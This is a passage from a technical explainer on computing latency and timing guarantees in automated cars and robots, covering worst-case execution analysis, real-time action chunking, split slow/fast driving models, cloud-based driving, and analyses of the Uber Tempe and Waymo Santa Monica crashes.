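Here θ is the longest response time for which the current gap is still safe, and α and β depend on the car's speed, acceleration and braking. The expression in square brackets is the spare gap in metres. The weight w is larger for late responses (0.1 instead of 0.05 in the paper's example), so a late response lowers the score by more than an equally early one raises it. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h might accelerate at 3 m/s² and can brake at 7 m/s², with a θ of 0.5 seconds. A response time of 0.3 seconds leaves 4.3 metres to spare and scores 0.22. If the response takes 0.7 seconds, the gap is 4.5 metres too short and the score is −0.45.

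Zhao and colleagues used the company's simulator to compare ways of dividing the programs between the ordinary and the graphics processor. The safety score, tail latency, average latency and maximum latency each ranked a different division first. The choice of measure therefore matters, but this doesn't show that the safety score is the right one. Users set its weights themselves, and if they average the score over a whole drive, many comfortable moments can hide one dangerous delay, as in an average latency. Maximum latency also did better than the other standard measures, because the longest delays typically occurred in heavy traffic and near-accidents.

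The study is now mainly of historical interest, since much of the slow software in those cars did not use neural networks. But running times still vary widely in newer systems, including He and Shi's car. Takano (2026), in *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher*, timed two versions of the Autoware program that locates the car by matching laser scans to a map. The program has 100 ms to process each scan. On inputs designed to be difficult, the easiest case took a median of 7.7 ms, and the slowest single run took 988 ms.

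### Calculating the worst case

Since testing can miss rare delays, engineers of critical systems try to calculate the worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long a program can take on given hardware. On a simple processor, they list every path through the program, set a maximum number of repetitions for each loop, add up the clock cycles along each path, and take the largest total. If a loop runs at most 64 times at 20 cycles each, and the rest of the program takes 300 cycles, the bound is 1,580 cycles, or 15.8 microseconds on a processor that runs at 100 million cycles a second.

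Caches make this harder. Suppose each pass through the loop includes one memory read, which takes one cycle if the data is in the cache and 100 cycles if not. An analyst who can't prove that the data will be there has to assume 100 cycles every time, so the bound rises to 7,916 cycles, five times as long. A modern AI chip has many cores and several levels of cache, and its programs compete for memory. The code of its graphics driver is often secret, so outsiders don't know how the driver orders the work. *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* (Toba, Yano and Azumi, 2025) calls the traditional analysis extremely difficult on such hardware. *DARIS* (2025) describes the usual worst-case estimates as overly conservative when several networks share a graphics processor.

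Takano's analysis of the scan-matching program shows that a correct bound can be too high to be useful. The program makes at most 31 passes over 2,000 laser points and compares each point with at most 64 nearby map cells, so it never needs more than 3,968,000 comparisons. Takano built an input that reaches this maximum, so this bound cannot be lowered. But finding the nearby cells could in theory require searching all 418,000 map cells for every point on every pass, or 25.9 billion steps. Even at a nanosecond per step, that would take 26 seconds, although the slowest run took less than one second.

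Takano therefore limits the amount of work, searches for inputs that require as much work as possible, and times those, without claiming a guaranteed time limit. A new version of the program also reserves all its memory in advance. The old version could request memory about 11 times for each point in each pass, and each request can take an unpredictable time. The new version's slowest run took 611 ms, still six times the time available.

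Worst-case running time can be bounded on graphics processors. In *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) control which kernels may run at the same time and which must wait, then calculate an upper bound on the running time of the whole task. Their method lowered the worst-case time by up to 32.8% compared with earlier methods. The bound presumably still depends on knowing how long each kernel can take when other parts of the chip are using the memory.

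### Bounds with a probability attached

A probabilistic worst-case execution time replaces "never longer than 200 ms" with a statement such as "longer than 200 ms at most once in a billion runs". Engineers estimate it from measurements. One method, extreme value theory, fits a curve to the slowest measured times and extends it to times longer than any observed. The result depends on where the engineer decides the slow tail begins, and Toba and colleagues note that there is no definitive rule for this. One of the theory's assumptions is that a delay in one run doesn't make a delay in the next more likely. *Probabilistic Models for the Execution Time in Stochastic Scheduling* (2020) reports that execution times often violate the theory's assumptions. The long runs of late scans in Pony.ai's cars are an example.

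Another method uses Markov's inequality, which holds for any distribution of times. For an execution time X, a limit b and any positive power k:

probability that X ≥ b is at most (average of Xᵏ) / bᵏ

Suppose a program takes 50 ms in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 200 ms in the remaining one. With k = 1, the inequality shows that the program exceeds 400 ms in at most 12.5% of runs. With k = 4, that bound falls to 0.03%. But high powers also give more weight to rare slow runs. For one Autoware program with many unusually slow runs, the best bound of this kind on the time exceeded in one run out of 1,000 was about twice the longest time measured. Toba and colleagues reduce this excess by replacing the power with a function that levels off, so extreme values count for less.

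The inequality is guaranteed to hold only if the average is exact. Engineers have to estimate the average from a sample, and the estimate will be too low if the sample includes none of the rare slow runs. Toba and colleagues estimated one-in-a-quadrillion run times from a million measurements, so most of that range is far beyond what they could observe. *Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) derives one-in-a-million run times from 10,000 measurements and acknowledges that its record of met deadlines is an observation, not proof that longer delays are impossible.

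Using the longest measured time as the deadline avoids the statistics, but it can waste a lot of capacity, and a later run may still take longer. Liu and colleagues describe a lane detector whose longest measured time was 340 ms, though it finished within 160 ms in over 95% of runs. A computer that reserved 340 ms for every image would be idle for more than half of that time.

### Chips with predictable timing

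Engineers can also choose hardware whose timing is easier to calculate, such as an FPGA, a chip whose circuits they can rewire for a particular task. A circuit that always performs the same steps takes the same number of clock cycles each time. Que and colleagues built two such circuits for a system that turns camera images into a three-dimensional map of occupied space. One takes 688,023 cycles, or 3.44 ms at 200 million cycles a second, regardless of what is in the images.

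They also ran a small image-recognition network 100,000 times on several chips. The input was always the same, so the variation came from the chips and their system software:

| Chip | Slowest response compared with the median |
|---|---|
| Kria KR260 (programmable logic) | 1.5 times |
| RTX 4090 (desktop graphics card), idle otherwise | 2.75 times |
| Jetson Orin NX (robot computer), worst run | 4.4 times |
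| NVIDIA L4 (data-centre graphics processor), worst run | 23.6 times |

The comparison favours the programmable chip because it had no other work, while the L4 was part of a shared cluster. Que and colleagues acknowledge that a graphics processor set up for real-time work would make the comparison fairer.

The programmable chip is also very slow, taking about 1.3 seconds to run the full system on each set of images. On a shared data-centre graphics processor, the same network took a median of 33.5 ms and a maximum of 57.5 ms over 2,000 runs. For a 100 ms deadline, the graphics processor is the better choice despite being less predictable, unless it has rare delays that 2,000 runs didn't reveal. Que and colleagues can prove the timing of only 11.6 ms of the programmable chip's 1.3 seconds. One of their circuits needs 4.7 ms for its calculations, but took up to 88.7 ms when other programs saturated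 the memory.

Que and colleagues added a watchdog timer so that a map would always arrive on time. If the new map isn't ready by the deadline, the watchdog sends the previous one, shifted to allow for the car's motion and marked as out of date. With a 100 ms deadline, every output arrived within 110.2 ms in 300,000 trials with a lighter substitute task. But a pedestrian who first appears during the late cycle is missing from the old map. Even when the new map was on time, the system recognised only 14.8% of the points occupied by pedestrians, far too few for automatic braking.

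Statically scheduled chips take the same idea further. The compiler, the software that translates a program for the chip, sets in advance what every part of the chip does in each clock cycle. This works best if the weights stay in on-chip memory, where access times are fixed. A chip with 200 megabytes of such memory could hold only a fiftieth of a model with 10 billion one-byte weights. A fixed schedule also loses the savings from models that do less work on easy scenes. If a model writes explanations, the schedule would have to reserve time for the longest one.

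Running one network at a time can make a graphics processor more predictable, but it often leaves part of the processor idle. *COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU* (2024) describes software that gives each program exclusive use of the graphics processor in turn. This isolated the programs from each other, but slowed down those that need the CPU and the graphics processor to work together. Some newer chips consist of many small tiles, and *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) describes a way to isolate driving tasks from other work on these chips. The driving tasks' 99th-percentile latency stayed close to its level without competing work, but a busy task can't freely borrow idle tiles.

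### The gap between theory and deployed systems

Faster or steadier chips solve only part of the timing problem. In their July 2026 review, Yano and Azumi list six requirements that an automated car has to meet at the same time:

- The whole chain from sensor to actuator has a limited latency.
- Each piece of work finishes by its own deadline.
- Data is recent, and the data that the software combines comes from nearly the same moment.
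- Engineers know how likely each delay is.
- The emergency stop always works, even while other functions fail.
- The computer notices that it is going to miss a deadline before it does.

The third requirement can fail even if every program finishes on time. If a camera image and a laser scan are taken 100 ms apart, a car crossing at 50 km/h appears in two places 1.4 metres apart.

Yano and Azumi find that researchers have methods for each of the six requirements, but none that covers them all for the same car. Most theory sets a deadline for a single task, although safety depends on a whole chain of tasks. It also tends to address one measure of timing at a time, consider only the ordinary processor, and assume that execution times vary little. The analysis ends at a missed deadline, which is when a car has to begin its emergency stop. Deployed software is part of the reason for the gap,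 because its communication layer runs hidden tasks that compete for the same processors.

Yano and Azumi suggest separating the variation in execution time that is due to the scene from the rest. If 50 pedestrians always take longer to process than five, that difference isn't random. A single probability of a late response for all scenes would be misleading, because late responses could be rare overall but common at crowded junctions. Yano and Azumi would therefore calculate the expected time from the scene and use probabilities only for the remaining variation.

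The computer also has to predict a missed deadline early enough for the car to stop safely, but if it predicts one too early, the car stops for delays that would have resolved themselves.

### Detecting and handling a fault

A computer can also fail outright. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, the manufacturer works out for each hazard the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time between a fault and a possible dangerous event if nothing intervenes. The system must detect the fault and finish reacting to it before that interval ends.

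Suppose a steering fault accelerates a car sideways at 2 m/s² when its wheels are half a metre from the lane marking. Without correction, the car crosses the marking after 0.7 seconds. A backup that can push back equally hard needs the distance the car has already drifted to stop it, so it must take over within 0.5 seconds of the fault. If the main computer sends a signal every 50 ms and the backup reacts to three missing signals, detection takes up to 150 ms, which leaves 350 ms for the switch. If the wheels were only 10 centimetres from the marking, the backup would have to take over within 0.22 seconds of the fault.

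The standard's target for the most dangerous hazards is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. To match that, a computer that makes ten decisions a second would have to be dangerously late less than once in 3.6 trillion decisions. But the standard deals with faults, and a computer that is slow at a busy junction may be working as designed. A car needs both functional safety, which is what Zhao and colleagues call the absence of faults, and nominal safety, their term for safe, timely decisions by a fault-free system.

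### Why a backup takes more than one spare computer

In an ordinary car, the power steering can switch itself off after a fault because the driver can still turn the wheel with more effort. Engineers call such a system fail-safe. Similarly, surgical robots can often rely on staff beside the patient to take over. A driverless car has nobody to take over, so its steering and brakes must be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault, at least until the car has stopped. Stopping from 100 km/h with gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes over nine seconds, and reaching a safe place to stop can take much longer.

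Switching off safely after a fault takes less hardware than carrying on. Two computers that check each other's results can detect that one of them is wrong, but not which one, so they can only shut down. To continue, a car needs either a third computer to outvote the faulty one, or two self-checking pairs, so that one pair can take over if the other drops out. The steering and brakes also need spare motors, power supplies and data connections.

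Shared parts can cancel most of the benefit of a second computer. If each of two computers fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. If just 1% of failures affect both, for instance because they share a power supply, both fail about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Complete separation avoids this, but Yano and Azumi point out that it uses up a car's limited power, weight and computing capacity. They would prefer to run critical and less critical programs on shared hardware, but they regard proving that the two kinds of program can't disturb each other as an unsolved problem.

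Duplicate hardware also doesn't protect against shared software problems. Two identical chips running the same neural network will usually misread the same image, and a crowded junction will slow both down. A backup that takes over when the main system is late therefore needs simpler software. For example, the dead reckoning in Autoware's emergency stop takes no longer when more pedestrians are in view.

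## Systems that keep acting while they compute

A car or robot can use a model that is slower than its deadline if it has something sensible to do until the answer arrives. One way is to write a program that always has an answer ready and improves it while time allows. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) named such programs anytime algorithms.

One example is a robot that identifies objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and somebody behind it puts objects on at irregular intervals, so the robot sometimes has plenty of time for an object and sometimes very little. An ordinary program that needs two seconds has no answer if it is stopped after 1.9 seconds. An anytime program can stop at any moment and return its best guess so far, and its guesses improve predictably with time. The robot can also pause the program and resume it later with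 almost no overhead.

When several objects are in view, the robot must divide its computing time among them. Suppose another tenth of a second would raise the chance of identifying a box correctly from 90% to 91%, and the chance of identifying a bottle from 60% to 70%. The robot should spend the time on the bottle. Dean and Boddy's scheduling method works backwards from the last deadline and gives each slice of time to the object whose answer would improve most. They show that the resulting schedule is within a small error of the best possible if each extra slice improves an answer by less than the one before.

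A program with a fixed running time works well enough if the time available hardly varies. On the road, that time varies widely, from 0.09 to 6.6 seconds in the earlier braking examples.

Most neural networks are not anytime algorithms. For example, a detector that needs 50 ms has no result after 40 ms. Flow matching comes closer, since software can estimate the finished sequence of movements after each correction step. But more steps don't always help. On a test with recorded drives, the planner in *SWIFT* scored 90.7 out of 100 with one step and 90.4 with five. For such models, it is more useful to plan beyond the next movement, so that the robot can follow one plan while the model computes another.

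### Following one plan while computing the next

The robot model π0.5 plans 50 movements at a time, enough for one second. Its developer, Physical Intelligence, used to have its robots carry out part of a plan, then stand still while the model computed. According to the company's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025), these pauses slowed the robots and also put them in situations that the model's training had not covered, because it had learned from demonstrations without pauses.

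Starting the next computation early removes the pauses, but the new plan can conflict with the movement already under way. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm avoiding an obstacle. The current plan takes the arm over the obstacle, and the next one takes it underneath. Either would work, but by the time the new plan is ready, the arm is already rising, and switching would jerk it downwards. Averaging the two plans makes the change gentler but can send the arm towards the obstacle.

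Their solution, real-time chunking, makes each new plan begin with the movements that the arm is going to make anyway. Suppose the arm makes one movement every 20 ms and the model needs 120 ms, so the arm makes six movements during the computation. If the current plan has 25 movements left, the software builds the new plan of 50 as follows:

- It fixes the first six movements, because the arm will have made them before the new plan is ready.
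- It keeps the next 19 close to the current plan, but less and less strictly, so the new plan can gradually depart from it if the camera image calls for something else.
- The model generates the last 25 freely.

The model does this during flow matching. At each correction step, the software estimates the finished plan, compares it with what remains of the current one, and adjusts the correction to reduce the difference. Image software uses the same technique, called inpainting, to fill a hole in a picture to match its surroundings.

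The method works only if

d ≤ s ≤ H − d

where H is the number of movements in a plan, d is the number the robot makes while the model computes, and s is the number it makes between the start of one computation and the start of the next. The left-hand part means that the model must finish one plan before it starts another. The right-hand part means that the current plan must not run out before the new one is ready. Together they limit the delay to half the length of a plan, or half a second for π0.5. The software has to estimate d in advance, and it uses the longest delay it has recently seen. A rare, much longer delay could still leave the robot without movements to carry out.

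Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on two-armed robots in 480 trials, which took 28 hours. The six tasks included lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable, folding clothes and making a bed. A mobile robot normally had a delay of 139 ms, of which the model took 97 ms and the network 21 ms. The researchers then added 100 or 200 ms. With real-time chunking, the robots got as much done per minute with 200 ms of added delay as with none. Robots that paused between plans got steadily less done as the delay grew. Robots that averaged successive plans shook violently enough at either added delay to trigger their protective stop.

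Real-time chunking also seems to prevent mistakes. Even when the researchers didn't count the pauses, the robots that paused took longer to make the same progress.

The extra calculations raised the model's own computing time from 76 to 97 ms. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, avoid this by simulating delays during training, so that the model learns to continue from a given set of movements. The total delay fell from 135 to 108 ms, and robots built boxes and made espresso about as well and as fast as before. In simulation, the new version coped better with long delays. However, the engineers have to choose the range of delays before training. For the real robots, they trained the model on delays of up to 200 ms, so it would not be trained for a longer one.

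These tests are better evidence for smooth movement than for quick reactions, because a blanket or a plate stays where it is while the model computes. *FASTER* (2026) makes a similar criticism of real-time robot models in general. If the robot in the example starts a new computation every 25 movements, it takes a picture every half second. When a cup tips over just after one picture, the robot can't detect it until the next, and the new plan takes another 0.12 seconds, so the robot reacts after 0.62 seconds. Tissue moving at 8 mm/s with a patient's breathing would travel 5 mm in that time. Running the model without a break would reduce the longest reaction time to 0.24 seconds, still twice the computing time.

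*React When You Need To* (2026) points out that existing methods run the model continuously or at a fixed rate, whatever is happening around the robot. Starting a computation as soon as something changes would remove the wait for the next picture, but the computation would still take 0.12 seconds.

The finding that delay did no harm may not hold for other robots and tasks either. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) reports that both versions of real-time chunking got substantially worse at high latency in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. It suggests that the way real-time chunking joins plans may keep the new plan too close to the old one.

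### A slow model and a fast one

Planning a second ahead is not enough if the model needs most of that second to interpret the scene. Some designs therefore give interpretation and control to separate models. Grover and colleagues describe NanoVLA, in which a large vision-language model does the reasoning while a small visual model controls the robot at a higher rate. A surgical robot could divide the work the same way, leaving force feedback to a simple local controller.

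*SWIFT*, from the company Hello Robotaxi and two Chinese universities, shows how such a pair can drive a simulated car. The slow model has 2 billion weights, and its developers trained it on driving videos to predict what the cameras will see next. Once a second, it processes the newest images from six cameras and updates its internal representation of the scene, which takes 941.5 ms. The fast model can use this representation directly, so the slow model doesn't generate video while the car drives.

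The fast model has 0.3 billion weights and runs on a separate processor. Every 100 ms, it plans a path for the next four seconds by combining the latest finished representation with the current camera images, which a small network encodes in less than 20 ms. Each decision takes 109.9 ms.

An update that starts at 0 seconds finishes at 0.94. The fast model first uses it for the decision at 1.0 seconds and last uses it at 1.9, because the next update isn't ready until 1.94. The fast model's information from the slow one is therefore always between 1.0 and 1.9 seconds old. For this to work, the system has to meet three timing conditions. Let U be the time between updates, W the time an update takes, P how far ahead the slow model has learned to predict, D the time between decisions, and A the time a decision takes:

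| Condition | In symbols | In the driving test | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each prediction reaches far enough ahead to last until the next update is ready | P ≥ U + W | 2.0 s ≥ 1.94 s | yes |
| Each update finishes before the next is due | W ≤ U | 0.94 s ≤ 1.0 s | yes |
| Each decision finishes before the next is due | A ≤ D | 110 ms ≤ 100 ms | no, by 10 ms |

Because it misses the last condition, the system could make only about nine decisions a second on a real road instead of the ten it was designed for. It meets the other two narrowly, and a processor that took 7% longer for each update would fall behind. If updates took twice as long, they could start only about every two seconds, and the predictions would have to reach almost four seconds ahead. In a test on recorded drives, using a four-second span without changing the schedule lowered the score by 0.5 to 1.2 points.

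The developers ran the system on two NVIDIA H20 data-centre processors and have not tested it in a vehicle. They timed only eight of the slow model's updates for the driving test, far too few to find the rare long delays that matter on a road. The car also has to stand still at the start while the slow model collects eight seconds of scenes.

### What the delay test adds

In the standard version of this driving test, the simulator waits for every decision of the fast model, so the headline score of 80.3 includes no decision delay. The developers also ran the 220 routes three times at each of several delays:

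| Delay before a command takes effect | Driving score | Routes completed successfully, out of 660 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80.3 | 372 |
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 344 |
| 500 ms | 50.2 | 110 |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 6 |

The 100 ms row is close to the fast model's actual computing time, and the 1,000 ms row is close to the delay if every decision had to wait for the slow model. Keeping the slow model out of the car's immediate reactions therefore results in a modest loss instead of near-total failure.

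The comparison probably exaggerates that difference, because the simulated car held its steering and pedals still during each delay instead of following its latest four-second path. A car that followed the path still could not react to anything new until the next decision took effect.

A separate test on recorded drives suggests that splitting the work loses little accuracy. A version in which every decision waited for the slow model took 928 ms and scored 93.9. The version with two processors took 198 ms, including the time to compare 53 possible paths, and scored 94.0 to 94.2. But in this test the car's decisions don't change the input it gets next, so small errors can't build up.

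### Events the slow model did not foresee

Suppose a child runs into the road 0.3 seconds after the slow model takes its images, too late to be included in the update in progress. The next update starts at 1.0 seconds, and the fast model first uses it at 2.0, which is 1.7 seconds after the child appeared. A car at 50 km/h travels 24 metres in that time. The slow model's interpretation of an event takes between one and two seconds to affect the driving, depending on when the event happens. Until then, the fast model has to handle the event alone.

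The developers hid the current road images from the fast model to test how much the car's driving depended on them. The car then successfully handled 62% of emergency-braking situations, down from 88%, and 40% of situations where it had to give way, down from 60%. These drops may overstate the effect, since the fast model had learned to rely on the images and the developers didn't retrain it without them.

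A version retrained without the slow model scored 87.9 on the recorded drives, compared with 90.7 for the pair. The fast model therefore provides most of the driving ability measured by that test, and the slow one adds a useful but limited improvement. The pair also tolerates some lateness. Its score hardly changed when the slow model's information was up to 1.5 seconds old, and fell to 89.4 at two seconds.

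The division works best for situations that last longer than the slow model's delay. A policeman who waves traffic onto the wrong side of the road is likely to be there for minutes, so the slow model has time to interpret the gesture. The fast model only has to recognise that something unusual is happening and slow the car down. If it fails to do so, the car may pass the policeman before the slow model finishes.

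A robot faces the same limit when its target changes course. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) shows a robot that adjusts its reach and catches a ball after the ball's speed suddenly changes, while π0 misses it. This is a single example, but it shows that the arm's controller needs current information, however good the slower reasoning is.

### Driving from the cloud

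The slow model can run in a data centre instead of in the car. Private cars are parked for about 95% of the day, so a city would need far fewer chips if its cars shared them. In *Can the Cloud Drive?*, Parsa, Han and Choi (2026) estimate that carrying the hardware for a large vision-language-action model costs up to $8,500 per car per year. They also calculate when a shared computer could respond fast enough, using New York City as their example.

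They set two time limits. A decision that controls the car immediately has a limit of 100 ms, because the car makes ten decisions a second. A decision that only refines the car's plan has a limit of 300 ms, provided that a controller in the car can always react within 100 ms on its own. In both cases, 99.999% of the answers must arrive on time.

Even without network delay, a large model doesn't yet meet the shorter limit. Parsa and colleagues base their calculation on NVIDIA's Alpamayo running on a B300, a data-centre chip from 2025. They assume that the model writes 16 tokens of reasoning, reading 15.6 GB from memory for each, and then produces a path in 17 steps, reading 22.9 GB for each. The chip can read about 5,600 GB a second in practice, about 20 times as much as Thor, so reading the total of 639 GB takes 114 ms. With the remaining calculations, the sensors and the final safety checks,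 the minimum is 132 to 164 ms, depending on how much processing the car does itself.

The network adds delays that vary with the number of cars in each mobile cell. A car that sends raw sensor data needs about 100 megabits a second. If it first extracts the important features from its images, it needs about 25. The average extra wait for a shared connection is

extra wait = transmission time × load / (1 − load)

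where load is the fraction of the cell's capacity in use. On 5G-Advanced, an upgrade of today's 5G, sending the extracted features for one decision takes about 3.6 ms on an empty cell. The extra wait is another 3.6 ms when the cell is half full, but 32 ms when it is 90% full. A connection that works well at night can therefore fail at rush hour.

Parsa and colleagues project that the minimum time a large model needs, excluding network delay, will fall below 100 ms in 2027. In a busy part of the city, cars that send extracted features could meet the 100 ms limit by about 2028 with 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. With 5G-Advanced, they could meet it only in lightly used cells, starting in about 2029 at the earliest. Large models can meet the 300 ms limit from 2026, but only in cars with an onboard controller to fall back on.

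These dates depend heavily on the assumptions, some of which make the cloud look too slow. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two would halve the reading time to about 57 ms. The calculation also treats the path as a series of 17 steps, although flow matching can produce it much faster. Parsa and colleagues acknowledge that either change would bring the dates forward by several years.

Other assumptions favor the cloud. The 6G figures are targets set by an international standards body, not measurements from a working network. The growth in chip speed is extrapolated from four chips. The calculation spreads cars evenly over the city's 10,000 or so cells, although a busy cell may carry three to five times the average. It also allows only 5 ms for the sensors, but sensing took almost half of the 164 ms of computing time in the shuttle that Yu and colleagues described.

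Parsa and colleagues also treat the delays in the network and the data centre as independent of each other. Heavy traffic could increase all of them at once, which would make very late answers more common than the calculation predicts.

Even the 99.999% target allows many late decisions. A car that makes ten decisions a second could have a late one every 2.8 hours. If 10% of New York's 2.2 million vehicles drove this way and 45% of those were on the road, the target would allow about ten late decisions every second across the city. Each car has to be able to handle its late decisions without the network.

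### What has to stay on board

A car that gets its plans from the cloud still needs its own sensors, some processing of their data, and a controller that can brake and steer within 100 ms. Parsa and colleagues estimate that a car extracting features for a large model itself needs 550 trillion operations a second, slightly more than one Thor chip can do. Sending raw data instead reduces this to 5 trillion but uses four times as much network capacity.

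The study's cost comparison for the 300 ms limit leaves out the controller that takes over when an answer is late, so it understates the cost of using the cloud.

Parsa and colleagues recommend that regulators require a fallback in every such car, either a complete small driving model on board or a system that does most of the processing in the car and sends only a compact summary to the cloud. The summary needs just 3 megabits a second, so it can get through on a poor connection. With no connection at all, only a complete model on board can keep the car driving. They estimate that a small one needs 85 trillion operations a second, about a sixth of what one Thor chip can do.

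## Road crashes, stalled robotaxis and remote help

The best-documented case of an automated car reacting too late is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car had been travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its *Vehicle Automation Report*.

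### Where the time went in Tempe

The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next four seconds, the software kept changing its classification of her:

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 s | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the next lane |
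| 3.8 to 2.7 s | vehicle and unknown object by turns | standing still and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's movement from its type and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's type. It could not calculate a speed from a single position, so it usually treated the object as stationary. If the type then stayed the same for a moment, the software assumed that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software did not predict that the woman would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact.

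At that point, the software planned to steer around her on the right, but she was walking in that direction, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up by more than 5 m/s² each second. In an emergency, the system held back its braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

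After that second, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within the same limits. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before the impact it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The NTSB gives no figures for the computer's speed, but a slow chip can't explain this timeline. The car was about 110 metres away when its radar detected the pedestrian. Stopping from 45 mph takes 29 metres at 7 m/s², so the car could have computed for about four seconds and still stopped in time, or a little over three if the brakes built up force as slowly as Uber's limit required. The software also changed its classification several times in about a second, so the computer was producing new results quickly. A faster chip would have made the same mistakes sooner, and even if it had recognised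 the emergency 0.3 seconds earlier, the one-second suppression would have ended only half a second before impact.

The suppression made the crash worse, but the car would probably have hit the pedestrian without it. When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from her, and stopping would have taken 26 metres even with full braking at 7 m/s² from that moment. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression and let braking build up four times as fast. With those settings, the car would have hit her at roughly 23 mph instead of 39.

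The earlier errors mattered more. Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software, which kept an object's earlier positions when the software reclassified it. The company reported that this version recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran the test and knew what the software had to find, so the result is weak evidence about how the new version would handle other pedestrians. But the test used the original sensor data, and the NTSB's list of technical changes does not include a faster computer.

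The Volvo also had built-in automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), concludes that this removed a layer of protection. It identifies the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone, and lists Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause. It also finds that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

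### The child in Santa Monica

Uber's car had several seconds to react, but a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, had very little time. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. On the morning of 23 January 2026, one of its cars, with nobody on board, hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of a car queuing at a stop sign and hurried into the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

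Waymo said its car detected the girl as soon as she emerged and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her (IBTimes UK, *Waymo Admits One of Their Robotaxi's Hit a Child in California*). The company estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Wessling, 2026, *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child*).

These speeds allow a rough estimate of the difference in reaction time. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s² from 17 mph, the automated car brakes for the last 3.6 metres before the impact and the human for the last 1.3. A car at 17 mph covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds, so Waymo's estimate implies that its car reacted about 0.3 seconds sooner than an attentive person would have. That is plausible given the human reaction times reported earlier, but checking it would require the video and the car's data.

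The same figures suggest that the car almost stopped in time. From 6 mph, it needed only another half a metre. Reacting 0.07 seconds sooner would have given it that distance, so this may be one of the few crashes that a slightly faster computer would have prevented. Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 would also have been enough, because it would have shortened the braking distance by 0.9 metres.

The comparison with a human driver tests only reactions if it assumes that the human was also driving at 17 mph. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a line of cars outside a school. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, is investigating whether the car was cautious enough, given the time of day and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). It will also examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, including whether they keep to speed limits,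 and what the car did after the collision.

The speed limit at the place of the collision was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. A car could have left that zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph within eight metres by accelerating gently, so the facts released so far don't establish the claim in Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the car was probably speeding moments before the collision. The car's speed record would settle the question. NTSB's preliminary account, from March 2026, gives neither the impact speed nor a cause, and in June NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the case as ongoing.

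### The San Francisco blackout

A car that is unsure what to do can often stop and wait for help. In December 2025, a power outage affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. They also sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo does not say how many cars this affected or how long they waited.

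A small shortage of staff can cause a long wait. Suppose the people on duty can answer 40 requests a minute, and 50 arrive. After ten minutes, 100 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one waits two and a half minutes, even if each answer takes only a few seconds once somebody reads the question. Faster chips or networks would hardly shorten that wait. Reducing the number of requests would help more, and Waymo chose to do that. It introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution, and is now giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

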